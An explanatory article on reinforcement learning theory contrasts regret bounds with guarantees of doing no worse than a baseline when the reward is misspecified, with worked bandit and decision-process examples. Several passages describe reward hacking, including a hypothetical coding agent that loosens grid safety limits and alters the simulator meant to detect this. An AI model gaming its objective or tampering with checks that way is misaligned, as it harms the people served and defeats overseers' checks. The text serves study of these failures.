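# Regret Against the Optimum and Guarantees of Doing No Worse Than a Baseline, When the Reward Is Wrong

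## What do the two guarantees promise, and when do they disagree?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system takes actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have applied it to video games, traffic control, insulin dosing and the training of chatbots. Theorists offer two main kinds of guarantee about how well such a system will do when it is put to work. A *regret bound* limits how far the system falls short of the best possible behaviour, and *safe policy improvement* limits how far it can fall below the behaviour already in use.

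Proofs of both kinds of guarantee normally assume that the reward measures what people care about. Designers can rarely ensure this, so they write down a reward that resembles their goal, or train a model to predict one. A capable system may then find behaviour that scores well but serves the goal badly. How much protection each guarantee still gives depends on exactly what it bounds.

### Bandits, decision processes and policies

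The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A player faces K machines. Machine i pays a random amount Xᵢ, the player does not know the machines' averages, and each play reveals only the payout of the machine played. The best average is

μ* = max E[Xᵢ], over i = 1, …, K,

and the player wants to use the machine that has it as often as possible. Cesa-Bianchi, in the lecture slides *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives the example of a website choosing what to show its next visitor: the items are the machines and their response rates are the averages. The monograph by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, concentrates on two extreme cases, one where payouts come independently from fixed distributions and one where an adversary sets them.

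Pulling a lever in this basic bandit leaves the next round as it was. Most tasks are different: a car that brakes now will be somewhere else a second later. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds this. At each step the system is in a state s, takes an action a, collects a reward R(s, a), and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *return* under the reward R, in the form that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use in *Correlated Proxies*, is

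J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …].

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as one now. The factor 1 − γ only rescales the total, so that a policy earning 1 at every step has a return of 1.

The same quantity has another form. The *occupancy measure* μ_π(s, a) is the share of discounted time that policy π spends in state s taking action a, and the return is the average reward under those shares:

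J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

A policy that spends 90% of its time where the reward is 1 and 10% where it is −5 has a return of 0.4. A policy's occupancy measure can change a lot even when its actions barely change. In a simulator of diabetes patients, Laidlaw and colleagues show that a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the usual one at each decision and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

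The *true reward* R scores what people care about. The *proxy reward* R̃ is what the system optimises. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort the ways a proxy can go wrong, using road traffic as the example. A proxy can give the right quantities the wrong weights, for instance by penalising acceleration, and so carbon emissions, too lightly. It can measure a different quantity from the one that matters, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Or it can cover too narrow a domain. A city that monitors only its highways, for example, may push congestion onto local streets. When they trained a large policy network on average speed, the network stopped the cars under its control from merging onto the highway. The many cars already on the highway sped up, but the few on the ramp stayed stuck, so the average commute got longer.

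A reward is *misspecified* when it has an error that, unlike noise, more data from the same source will not correct. A million more speed readings would give a very precise average speed but would still not measure commuting time.

### The identity that joins regret and improvement

Fix one reward R. Let π* be the best policy under it and π_b the *baseline policy*, meaning the one already in use or the one that collected the data. Then

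regret(π) = J(π*, R) − J(π, R),

improvement(π) = J(π, R) − J(π_b, R).

Add the two lines and J(π, R) cancels. What remains is J(π*, R) − J(π_b, R), which is the baseline's own regret. So

**regret(π) = regret(π_b) − improvement(π).**

For a given reward and baseline, the baseline's regret is fixed, so lowering a policy's regret by one unit raises its improvement over the baseline by one unit. The two measures therefore always rank policies the same way under a single reward. Bounds on them rule out different outcomes, because regret is measured from the optimum and improvement is measured from the baseline.

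Suppose the best policy earns 100 and the baseline earns 60, so the baseline's regret is 40. A regret bound of 10 means the new policy earns at least 90, a gain of at least 30 over the baseline. A regret bound of 50 means it earns at least 50, which allows a loss of up to 10. In general, a regret bound ε ensures that the new policy does no worse than the baseline only if ε is at most the baseline's regret. Regret bounds usually tighten as data comes in, so a learner might have a bound of 50 early on and 10 much later. Until the bound falls to 40, it allows the learner's policy to do worse than the baseline.

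The other guarantee, doing no worse than the baseline, means the new policy scores at least 60, so its regret is at most 40. It gives no tighter bound, because a method that returns the baseline unchanged satisfies the guarantee and has a regret of 40.

Which guarantee is more useful depends on how good the baseline is. If the baseline's return rises from 60 to 98 and the optimum stays at 100, the regret bound of 10 allows a loss of 8 relative to the baseline, while the baseline guarantee implies a regret of at most 2. If the baseline's return is only 5, the regret bound ensures a gain of at least 85, while the baseline guarantee ensures only a return of at least 5. To tell whether ε is small enough to rule out doing worse than the baseline, one has to know the baseline's regret, which depends on the return of the best policy. The baseline's own return is often easier to find out, since the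 baseline is already in use.

In practice the baseline guarantee has a margin and a failure probability. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, state it for a policy computed from past data as

Pr( J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) > 1 − δ,

where ζ is the loss that the user will tolerate and δ the accepted chance of failure. With ζ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the new policy in the example earns at least 55 with a probability above 95%. The name "improvement" is thus a little generous: as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the slack means that the new policy need not improve on anything. A stricter version appears in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), where the user adopts a new policy only after certifying, with high probability, that it beats the baseline. The experiments there vary the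 gap between baseline and optimum, which is the baseline's own regret, or equivalently the most that any method could gain.

The word "regret" can mislead in this literature. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) uses regret "w.r.t. the baseline policy" to mean improvement over the baseline with its sign reversed. This differs from the baseline's shortfall from the optimum, which is the term on the right of the identity.

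The discussion so far has used a single reward. With a proxy reward R̃ and a true reward R, the identity holds under each, but it does not relate the two versions to each other. A theorem about regret or improvement under the proxy therefore implies something about the true reward only with a further assumption about how the two rewards are related.

### How optimising an incomplete reward ends below the start

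*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models when a proxy can cause harm by ignoring some things people care about, even if everything it counts is good. In the model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's utility U rises with every one of them. Resources are limited, so a state s must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. This constraint rules out having everything at once. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the proxy depends on fewer than L of the attributes. The optimiser starts from an initial state and moves through feasible states, by any route, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

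One example is a system that ranks online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall utility is the sum of the four. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure. As the system optimizes this proxy, overall utility rises at first, levels off, and then drops below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of the four attributes.

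The paper's first theorem is that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. The optimiser could then reduce that attribute slightly without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled. The theorem does not yet show harm, because the floor might be tolerable.

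The main theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy causes harm. Suppose that for every level of utility u, however low, the set of states that the resource constraint allows and that people value at u or more is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction then makes the world either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, for any u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, there is a threshold for the attribute's floor. If the floor lies below that threshold, optimisation eventually takes true utility to u or lower. The converse also holds, so compactness is necessary as well as sufficient. One sufficient condition for compactness is, roughly, diminishing returns: the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute grows, utility and resource use each add up across attributes, and the resources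 needed for another unit never become negligible.

To see the sizes involved, suppose two attributes, x and y, share a budget x + y = 12. True utility is 2 ln x + ln y, the proxy is x alone, and the world starts at (6, 6). The last column of the table uses a different true utility, 2√x + √y, for the same states.

| State (x, y) | 2 ln x + ln y | 2√x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 6), the start | 5.375 | 7.35 |
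| (8, 4) | 5.545, the optimum | 7.66 |
| (9.6, 2.4) | 5.40 | 7.75, the optimum |
| (11.99, 0.01) | 0.363 | 7.03 |
| (12, 0) | no lower limit on the way here | 6.93 |

Under the logarithmic utility, raising x from 6 to 8 makes people better off. Raising it past 8 reverses the gain, and at about x = 9.7 their utility is back at its starting level. At (11.99, 0.01) their utility is 0.363, and each further tenfold cut in y lowers it by about another 2.3, without limit.

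At (11.99, 0.01), regret on the proxy is 0.01 and improvement over the start is 5.99, so a regret bound and a baseline guarantee proved for x would both hold comfortably. On the true utility, regret is 5.18 and improvement is −5.01. The identity still holds, since the start's regret of 0.17 plus the loss of 5.01 equals 5.18.

Under the square-root utility, the same proxy and optimiser do far less damage. Even when y falls to zero, utility ends at 6.93, which is 0.42 below the start and 0.82 below the optimum. The two utilities have different units, so I compare ratios instead of raw losses. In the logarithmic case, the loss at y = 0.01 is about thirty times the gain available at the start. In the square-root case, the loss at y = 0 is roughly equal to that gain. The size of the loss here depends much more on the form of the utility than on whether it is measured from the optimum or from the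 start. The logarithm is probably more realistic if y is clean water, but if y is the choice of paint colours, even the square root may overstate the harm.

The theorem's compactness condition separates the two cases in the same way. Let the attributes be a = ln x and b = ln y, which can fall without limit. The condition holds for the logarithmic utility, which becomes 2a + b, but fails for the square-root utility, which never drops below zero however far a and b fall.

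The philosopher Sven Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness excludes every utility that is bounded below, yet optimising a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The square-root case mildly supports him. He also objects that the theorem shows harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, which may not be possible. In his example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimising the proxy leads to about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. A world that started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, loses 1.75, while one that started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, gains 0.25. Regret is about 2.4 in both cases, because both end in the same state and the optimum is 6.64. Only the comparison with the starting point shows whether optimising the proxy did harm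 or good.

A complete list of attributes does not solve the problem. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that reward every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates. They prove that if the set of feasible states is bounded, every state on the efficient frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling, is the end point of some such proxy. In the example, every division of the 12 units is on the frontier. The proxy 1,199 ln x + ln y counts both attributes, and its optimum is exactly (11.99, 0.01).

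### What counts as a misspecification catastrophe

A *misspecification catastrophe* occurs when optimising a misspecified reward makes true value fall far below the status quo. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term. The harm must come from a system that was good at pursuing the wrong objective, so a flood that ruins a harvest does not count, and neither does a robot that falls because it was poorly trained.

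Published definitions differ mainly in the reference point they use. Cross and colleagues call a proxy "η-catastrophic" if optimising it ever harder is certain to bring expected human value down to η or lower. They measure severity as regret, the gap between η and the value of the best state. The level η can be anywhere from the worst value up to just below the best. In the logarithmic example, if η were set at 5.5, a proxy that brought value to 5.45 would be η-catastrophic even though it left everybody better off than at the start.

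Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, place the threshold at or below what they call contemporary value. Formally, this is the best expected value of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. They think of it as the designer's position before any AI is deployed. For a company that runs an electricity grid, it is the value of the grid under its present human managers. An AI coding agent that did nothing would preserve that value. A very capable agent that minimised recorded outages might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator meant to catch the change, until a blackout followed. Laidlaw and colleagues also use existing behaviour as the baseline. They define reward hacking as a policy optimised for a reasonable proxy earning less true reward than the base policy,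 by any amount. A misspecification catastrophe is a large drop of the same kind.

There are good reasons to measure from the status quo. Regret counts a missed gain the same as an actual loss. In the earlier example, the baseline earns 60 and the best policy earns 100. If someone discovers that a policy worth 1,000 had been possible all along, the regret of current practice jumps from 40 to 940, although nobody's life has changed. The status quo is also the actual alternative to deploying the system. And people have some experience of what it is worth, which they don't have of the optimum under a true reward they cannot write down. But the status quo may be neither good nor stable, and then the choice of reference point needs more scrutiny.

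By the identity, a policy whose true reward is D below the baseline's has regret equal to D plus the baseline's regret. Every misspecification catastrophe therefore involves large regret on the true reward, and a small enough bound on that regret would rule out all of them. Large regret does not imply a catastrophe, however, since a policy can have enormous regret and still do exactly as well as the baseline.

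## How do regret bounds work, and what do they take for granted?

Whether anyone can prove a useful bound on true regret depends on what regret proofs assume. Most of the theory concerns a learner that doesn't know at first which actions are good and has to earn reward while it finds out.

### Regret that grows more slowly than time

Let Iₜ be the machine that a bandit player picks in round t, and μ(Iₜ) its average payout. Over n rounds, the player's *cumulative regret* is

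Rₙ = nμ* − E[μ(I₁) + … + μ(Iₙ)].

The player earns μ* − Rₙ/n per round on average, so average performance approaches the optimum whenever Rₙ grows more slowly than n. For example, if Rₙ equals √n, the average loss per round is 0.01 over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million.

Some sensible-looking learners fail this test. Suppose the best of ten machines pays 0.6 on average and the other nine pay 0.5. A learner plays the machine with the best record 90% of the time and a random machine the other 10%. Even after it has identified the best machine, it loses an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 a round, or 9,000 over a million rounds and 90,000 over ten million. To do better, it has to explore less as it learns more, but not cut back so early that it settles on the wrong machine.

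### The upper-confidence-bound algorithm

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyse a simple rule called UCB1 that manages this for any payouts between 0 and 1. The learner plays each machine once. From then on, in each round t, it computes an index for every machine,

(average payout so far) + √(2 ln t / m),

where m is the number of times it has pulled that machine, and it plays the machine with the highest index.

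The square root is the width of a confidence interval. By a standard inequality, the average of m payouts falls below the true mean by more than this width with probability at most 1/t⁴, so the index is almost always an overestimate. Picking the highest index means treating each machine as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow, a principle known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner gains if the chosen machine is that good, and otherwise the extra pull narrows the interval and tends to lower the index.

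Suppose that after 1,000 rounds machine A has averaged 0.60 over 900 pulls and machine B 0.50 over 100. A's index is 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B's is 0.50 + 0.37 = 0.87, so the learner plays B even though its average is lower. If both averages stayed the same, the learner would have to play B about 180 more times before B's index fell to A's.

The proof counts how often this can happen. Take a bad machine whose mean is Δ below the best. For the learner to choose it, at least one of three things must be true:

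- bad luck has pushed the best machine's index below its true mean;
- good luck has lifted the bad machine's average above its true mean by more than the interval's width;
- the bad machine's interval is still so wide that twice its width exceeds Δ.

Luck of either kind is so rare that, added up over all rounds, it accounts for fewer than five pulls on average. And the interval stops being too wide once the machine has had 8 ln n / Δ² pulls, since 2√(2 ln n / m) then equals Δ. So the learner pulls the bad machine about 8 ln n / Δ² times at most. Each pull costs Δ, which makes the machine's contribution to regret about 8 ln n / Δ. Adding up the bad machines gives

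Rₙ ≤ Σ 8 ln n / Δᵢ + a constant that does not depend on n.

With ten machines, gaps of 0.1 and a million rounds, UCB1 pulls each bad machine at most about 11,050 times, and its total regret is at most about 9,950. That limit is slightly more than the 9,000 lost by the learner that explores at random. Over ten million rounds, however, the UCB1 bound rises only to about 11,600, while the other learner's loss rises to 90,000. The bound is also conservative. In simulations by Auer and colleagues, a variant that accounted for each machine's observed variance did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly every case, although they could not prove a regret bound for it.

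As Δ shrinks, the bound 8 ln n / Δ goes to infinity, but the actual regret does not, because n pulls of a machine with gap Δ lose only nΔ. We can get a bound that holds for all gaps by choosing a threshold d. Machines with gaps below d together add at most nd to the regret, and each of the others adds at most about 8 ln n / d. The best choice of d makes the total about √(32 Kn ln n). For K = 10 and n = 1,000,000, this is about 66,500, or 0.07 a round.

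Better algorithms come closer to √(Kn), which is about 3,160 here, or 0.003 a round. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe one, MOSS, whose regret is at most a constant times √(Kn). *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) presents Exp3, which is designed for payouts set by an adversary. Exp3 picks machines at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with their estimated total payouts. If n is known in advance, its expected regret is at most √(2Kn ln K), which has a small explicit constant and is about 6,790 in the example.

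### How low regret can go

No algorithm can do much better than this. In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that regret must grow at least logarithmically. For machines that pay either 0 or 1, the bound is

Rₙ / ln n ≥ Σ Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ*), in the limit of large n.

Here kl(p, q) is the KL divergence between a machine that pays out with probability p and one that pays out with probability q. It measures how quickly a learner can distinguish the two from data. The theorem covers only learners that do reasonably well on every set of machines. Without that condition, a learner that always played machine 3 would be a counterexample, because it has no regret when machine 3 is the best.

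The proof compares two problems that are identical except for machine 2, which is bad in the first and slightly better than all the rest in the second. A learner that rarely pulls machine 2 in the first problem gets too little data to distinguish the two, so it also rarely pulls machine 2 in the second and incurs high regret there. To do well in both, it has to keep trying machine 2. In the example with means of 0.6 and 0.5, the Lai–Robbins expression at a million rounds is about 610, a sixteenth of the UCB1 bound. A later algorithm, KL-UCB, builds its confidence intervals from the KL divergence and essentially closes this gap.

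In the paper on Exp3, Auer and colleagues prove that for every algorithm and every n there are payout distributions on which expected regret is at least √(Kn)/20 (or n/20, if that is smaller). For ten machines and a million rounds, this is 158. This worst-case lower bound is consistent with the logarithmic upper bound because the gaps here may depend on n, whereas the logarithmic bound fixes the gaps and then lets n grow. The hard case has a gap Δ of about √(K/n), or 0.003 in this example. Detecting so small a difference takes on the order of 1/Δ² = 100,000 pulls of each machine, which would use all million rounds.

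### What kind of regret the bound covers

Cumulative regret counts every loss made while learning, whereas the regret defined in the previous section belongs to one policy. A learner that pulls the ten machines in rotation for a million rounds loses 90,000 along the way, but it will almost certainly know the best machine at the end, so the policy it recommends has a regret near zero. For bandits, a bound on cumulative regret also gives a bound on a policy's regret. A policy that picks one of the n rounds at random and uses that round's machine from then on has an expected regret of exactly Rₙ/n per pull, so the Exp3 bound gives at most 0.007. Cumulative regret matters for a system that learns on real patients or real traffic, while the final policy's regret matters for one that its designers train in a simulator and then freeze.

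Some bounds limit only expected regret, which is an average over possible runs. An expected regret of 6,790 is consistent with a learner that nearly always does well but, in 0.6% of runs, loses a full point in every one of the million rounds. For UCB algorithms, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the probability of regret proportional to n falls only as a power of n, and that algorithms that do not know n in advance can hardly improve on this. Exp3's regret varies so much that in a single run it might reach the order of n^(3/4), which is about 31,600 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √n.

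A high-probability bound limits the regret of all but a fraction δ of runs. Auer and colleagues obtain one by adding a confidence bonus to Exp3's estimates. With δ = 0.05, their theorem bounds regret at about 80,000 in the example, twelve times the bound on expected regret. Loose constants probably explain part of the difference. The high-probability bound is still the better one for someone worried about rare disasters, but it doesn't limit regret in the remaining 5% of runs.

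### From slot machines to decision processes

In a Markov decision process, an action affects what the learner can do next, so a mistake can keep reducing reward in later steps. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) measures how long the damage can last by the *diameter* D, which is the longest average time needed to get from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair. If a robot can move one room per step along a corridor of 31 rooms, the diameter is 30. If the corridor also has a hole the robot can't climb out of, the diameter is infinite.

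Their algorithm, UCRL2, applies optimism to whole models of the world:

1. From its counts so far, the learner estimates the average reward of each action in each state and the probabilities of the next state, with a confidence region around each estimate.
2. It considers every decision process that fits inside these regions and finds the one that promises the highest long-run average reward.
3. It follows a near-optimal policy for that process until it has doubled its earlier count for some state and action, and then starts again from step 1.

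With high probability the true process is among the candidates, so the average reward predicted by the optimistic model is at least about as high as the true optimum ρ*. The learner's regret is then at most roughly the difference between the reward the model predicted and the reward the learner collected. That difference comes from estimation errors, and the diameter D limits how much reward each error can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, being in one state rather than another can be worth at most D in total, because the learner could reach the better state within D steps on average and lose at most 1 per step. Estimation errors shrink like one over the square root of the number of visits, so their sum over T steps grows like √T.

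The resulting theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A T ln(T/δ)),

for S states and A actions. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for suitable sizes, every algorithm meets some process on which its expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT).

The upper bound shrinks relative to T, but it can take a very long time to become useful. With 20 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 30 and δ = 0.05, the bound after a million steps is about 265 million, although a learner can't lose more than about a million. The theorem guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 a step only after some 14 trillion steps. The lower bound at a million steps is about 1,160, which left a very large gap between the two bounds.

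Later work has narrowed the gap considerably. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) traces the progress. One line of research replaced the diameter D with the *bias span* H, the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make under an optimal policy. H is never larger than D and is often smaller. By 2019 the upper bound had come down to √(HSAT), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In 2024 an algorithm that was practical to compute reached this rate without being given H, but its proof guarantees the rate only after about H¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps. In the example, where H = 30, this is around 10⁸⁷ steps.

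Zamir and colleagues cut that waiting time to about H²S³A, or 72 million steps in the example, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the learner knows H, about 2.4 million steps are enough. Their algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to its estimates, as UCB1 does, but scales the bonus to the observed variance. When actions have fully predictable effects, regret hardly grows with time. The theory of regret is close to complete for processes small enough to list state by state. But the bounds still depend on the number of states, so they are of little direct use for a system whose states are camera images or conversations.

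### Three assumptions behind the bounds

In all of these theorems, the learner estimates its options from the rewards it observes, and the theorist computes regret from the same rewards. In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's description of the bandit game, the player "observes (and earns)" the payout of the chosen machine. The proofs allow the observed reward to be noisy but not wrong on average. If it were wrong on average, more data would narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong value. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study the case where "the observed reward may not be an unbiased estimate of the true reward". One of their examples is a program trained on a boat-racing game, for which a regret bound would concern only the score. The program got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but it lost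 every race.

Regret bounds also assume that the learner can lose only a limited amount in a single step. UCB1 requires payouts between 0 and 1, and Jaksch and colleagues note that their bounds grow in proportion to the range of possible rewards. In *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) assumes gaps of at most 1 because otherwise "even a single sample from this arm can cause a big regret bound". He treats this as a technical annoyance, which is reasonable for advertisements. But UCB1 begins by pulling every machine once. If one of the ten loses a million points per pull, the learner loses far more in its first ten rounds than the 9,950 that the earlier bound allowed for a million rounds. Rescaling the rewards to fit between 0 and 1 makes the theorem apply again, but converting the bound back to the original points multiplies it by about a million.

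The last assumption is that the learner can recover from every mistake. This holds automatically in bandits, where a pull doesn't change the next round, and in decision processes that restart at fixed intervals. Without restarts, Jaksch and colleagues write, "a finite diameter seems necessary for interesting bounds on the regret". A finite diameter means the agent "can never get stuck in a trap", as Everitt and colleagues put it. A learner has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what they do, and if the diameter is infinite, a single try can put the good states permanently out of reach.

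Newer results relax this condition only slightly. Many bounds that use the bias span allow states to which the learner can never return, provided that it would eventually leave them for good under every policy. They still assume that the learner's choices can't permanently cut off a state it could otherwise keep revisiting. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (November 2026), on how much data reinforcement learning needs, still assumes a finite diameter for its diameter-based result. Zamir and colleagues also analyse a version of regret that doesn't need this assumption, which compares the learner with the best it could do from its current state. Once the learner has fallen into a trap, this benchmark drops too, so the loss barely adds to the measured regret.

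## How can a method certify that a new policy is no worse than the old one?

A learner with a regret bound learns what an unfamiliar action does by trying it, which is often unacceptable. A hospital that wants a better treatment policy has records of past treatments and their outcomes, and it wants some assurance before it changes anyone's treatment. Researchers call learning from a fixed set of records, with no further trials, *offline* or batch reinforcement learning. The usual guarantee in this setting is the one stated earlier, with margin ζ and failure probability δ.

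The simplest way to use the records is to estimate from them how the world responds to each action, then compute the best policy for that estimate. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, tried this on a five-by-five grid where an agent has to reach the far corner and each move goes the intended way 75% of the time. The baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Over 100,000 repetitions with fresh records, the computed policy beat the baseline on average, but fairly often it was disastrous, sometimes even when the records were extensive. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the records only once or twice. If such an action happened to end well every time, the good outcome is certain in the estimated model, and searching for the highest estimated return tends to select actions with such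 errors. An offline learner can't correct the estimate by trying the action again, as UCB1 would.

Safe methods therefore replace optimism with pessimism. Where the data leave room for doubt, they assume the worst or stay with the baseline.

### Mixing in a little of the new policy

The oldest of these methods, conservative policy iteration, comes from a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. Its new policy follows a candidate π′ a small share α of the time and the old policy π otherwise.

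The *advantage* of an action is the extra total reward from taking it once and then going back to the old policy. Let A be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and M the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that it has in any single state. With J scaled by 1 − γ as before and advantages left unscaled,

J(mixture, R) − J(π, R) ≥ αA − 2α²γM / (1 − γ(1 − α)).

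The first term is the gain if the mixture visited the same states as the old policy. The second is a penalty for the possibility that it visits different ones. After following the candidate once, the mixture may reach a state the old policy seldom visits, where the candidate's next choice could be as bad as −M. This does harm only if the mixture follows the candidate at least twice, so the penalty contains α². If A is positive, a small enough α always gives a gain.

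When γ = 0.9, A = 0.2 and M = 0.5, mixing in 1% of the candidate raises the return by at least 0.0012. At 5% the bound is −0.0055, so it no longer rules out a loss, and for a complete switch it is −0.7. The largest share with a guaranteed gain is just under 3%. To make a large improvement, the method has to repeat this small step many times, with an accurate new estimate of A each time.

That makes the method demanding to run. As Laroche and colleagues point out, it must also restart the environment at will to sample it, which a hospital with a file of records can't do. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tried it on a four-by-four grid in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, and it needed more episodes to make a single change than their plots covered.

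Popular algorithms still take small steps, but without the proof. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) traces trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) to this line of work but concludes that it "cannot be considered safe". It places proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used approximation of TRPO, even further from this work. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke proved in *Deep SPI* (2025) that policy updates bring steady improvement if each stays within a defined neighbourhood of the current policy, in a setting where the system learns a model of its world as it goes. Their algorithm matched or beat PPO on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. These guarantees apply during online learning and compare each policy with the one before it.

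### Testing a candidate on records of the old policy

Thomas and colleagues treat offline improvement as a statistical test. They first have to estimate what the new policy would earn, using only episodes that the old one produced. For this they use *importance sampling*, which weights each recorded episode by how much more likely the new policy was to choose those actions:

weighted return = return × [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)].

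The probabilities of the world's responses cancel out of the ratio, so the method needs no model of the world. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return. If the new policy takes actions that the baseline never takes, the estimate is too low on average, which errs on the safe side.

The weights can vary enormously. Suppose doctors toss a fair coin to choose between two treatments at each of ten visits, and the new policy always gives the first treatment. Only one patient in 1,024 will have received the first treatment every time. That patient's outcome gets a weight of 1,024, and everyone else's gets zero. With twenty visits, only about one patient in a million will have received it every time. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data improvement methods of this kind need grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

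To guard against a lucky estimate, the algorithm works with a lower confidence bound:

1. It puts a fifth of the episodes in a training set and uses them to choose one candidate policy.
2. It computes a lower bound on the candidate's return from the remaining four fifths.
3. If the bound reaches a level that the user has set, such as the baseline's estimated return, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user keeps the old policy.

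The split matters because a test with a 5% error rate, applied to two candidates on the same data, can pass a bad one up to 10% of the time. A search through thousands of candidates would almost certainly find one that passed by luck. Likewise, if the user runs the whole procedure k times, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can be as high as kδ.

Thomas and colleagues compute the lower bound in three ways. The first, a concentration inequality, needs no assumption beyond the decision process itself, and they call the resulting algorithm "safe". The other two are a t-test, which assumes the average is normally distributed, and a bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times. They call these "semi-safe" because each relies on a false but reasonable assumption.

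On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock itself out of a valley, the safe version found an improvement with 900 episodes. It needed only 400 when cross-validation limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy, using the same kind of mixture as conservative policy iteration. The bootstrap version could certify improvements with as few as 50 episodes. At an allowed error rate of 5%, the incremental version accepted a bad policy in under 0.6% of trials on Mountain Car, and in none on the grid or in a marketing task built from a large company's data. Even the semi-safe tests were therefore conservative on these problems, though this doesn't prove they would be on others.

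### Comparing both policies in the same world

The user's level in step 3 is a fixed number, but the baseline's return is uncertain if nobody is sure how the world responds to actions. A cautious tester might require the new policy's worst plausible return to be at least as high as the baseline's best plausible return. Petrik and colleagues show that this test wastes information, because it evaluates the two policies in different possible worlds when both will face the same one.

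They collect all the models ξ that are consistent with the data into a set Ξ. A model belongs to the set if, for every state and action, its probabilities for the next state differ from the estimated ones by no more than a stated error. With ρ(π, ξ) for the return of policy π in world ξ, they then choose the policy that maximises

min over ξ in Ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ)].

The baseline scores zero here in every world, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true world is in the set, that policy is certain to do no worse than the baseline.

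Their small example has two possible worlds and a choice between two actions, a₁ and a₂:

| Policy | Return in world 1 | Return in world 2 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always a₁ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always a₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Coin flip between a₁ and a₂ | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each action beats the baseline in one world and only equals it in the other, so neither guarantees a gain. The coin flip gains half a point in both. A policy that picks a₁ with probability p gains p in world 1 and 1 − p in world 2, so its guaranteed gain is the smaller of the two, which is largest when p is a half. The coin flip still fails the cautious test, because its worst return is 1.5 and the baseline's best is 2. Even the baseline fails this test against itself, because its worst return is 1. Someone who cared only about the lowest possible return would prefer a₂ to the coin flip, since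 a₂ earns 2 in both worlds.

Petrik and colleagues also bound how far their policy π_S can fall short of the optimum. With unscaled returns and rewards between −R_max and R_max,

regret(π_S) ≤ min{ 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² × (e* + e_b), regret(π_b) },

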